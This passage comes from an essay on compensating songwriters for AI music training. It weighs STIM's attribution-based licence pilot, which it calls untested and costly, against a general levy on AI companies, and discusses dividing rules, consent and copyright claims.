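STIM is more cautious in its own explanation, where it calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method". At first, licensees have to submit attribution analyses monthly so that STIM can evaluate the technology. The explanation gives no error rates and doesn't mention tests by retraining.

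Published research on other methods gives limited support for precise payments. In the small symbolic models of Deng and colleagues, the best rank correlation with retraining was about 0.4, which is too low to justify a particular songwriter's share of a particular song.

The pilot could provide better evidence. It includes only a limited number of works, according to RouteNote's *STIM AI music licence*, so Songfox could feasibly retrain its model without selected groups of works and check whether the scores had predicted the effect. It could also plant new melodies in the catalogue and check whether their songwriters get paid when the model reproduces them.

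Cost could be a problem for larger services. The Suno judgment records a subscription of $10 a month for 500 songs, or two cents each. Scoring one song by unlearning takes about 40 processor-hours, which would cost far more. A service could use a faster method based on stored gradients, or score only a random sample of its output.

### The case for a general levy

A general levy avoids attribution by charging AI companies for training on copyrighted works, whatever their models generate. Han and colleagues cite legal scholars who have proposed such a levy, or a lump sum based on a company's revenue. They also cite European authors' societies, which want payment when a work has influenced an output. It is unclear how anyone would establish that influence.

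The main argument for a levy is that much of what a music model learns probably comes from many works at once, so there is often no single track whose owner should be paid. A levy also costs less to run, and nobody can increase their income by making tracks that get high attribution scores for every output.

A levy still needs a rule for dividing the money, and simple rules have problems. If a fund of €1 million were divided equally among a million works, the songwriter would get €1 for her track, while a producer with 10,000 quickly made tracks would get €10,000. STIM's equal division of training money has the same weakness. Dividing the fund by how often people listen to each work would reduce this problem, but would favour songwriters who are already popular.

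Some musicians also object to any system that pays them without first getting their consent. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes an open letter in which musicians' advocates demand informed consent as well as fair pay and transparency. A compulsory levy would meet only the demand for pay, unless it let artists withdraw their work. A voluntary licence like STIM's can include consent whether or not its payments rely on attribution.

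A levy would also give the songwriter nothing extra when a model reproduces her melody. She could still bring a copyright claim for that, as GEMA did, if the law kept such claims separate from the levy. Influence scores are still inaccurate, so combining a levy with copyright claims looks safer than dividing all the money by attribution. The levy would cover what the model learned from everyone, and only passages that appear distinctive would need a detailed investigation like the one in her case.
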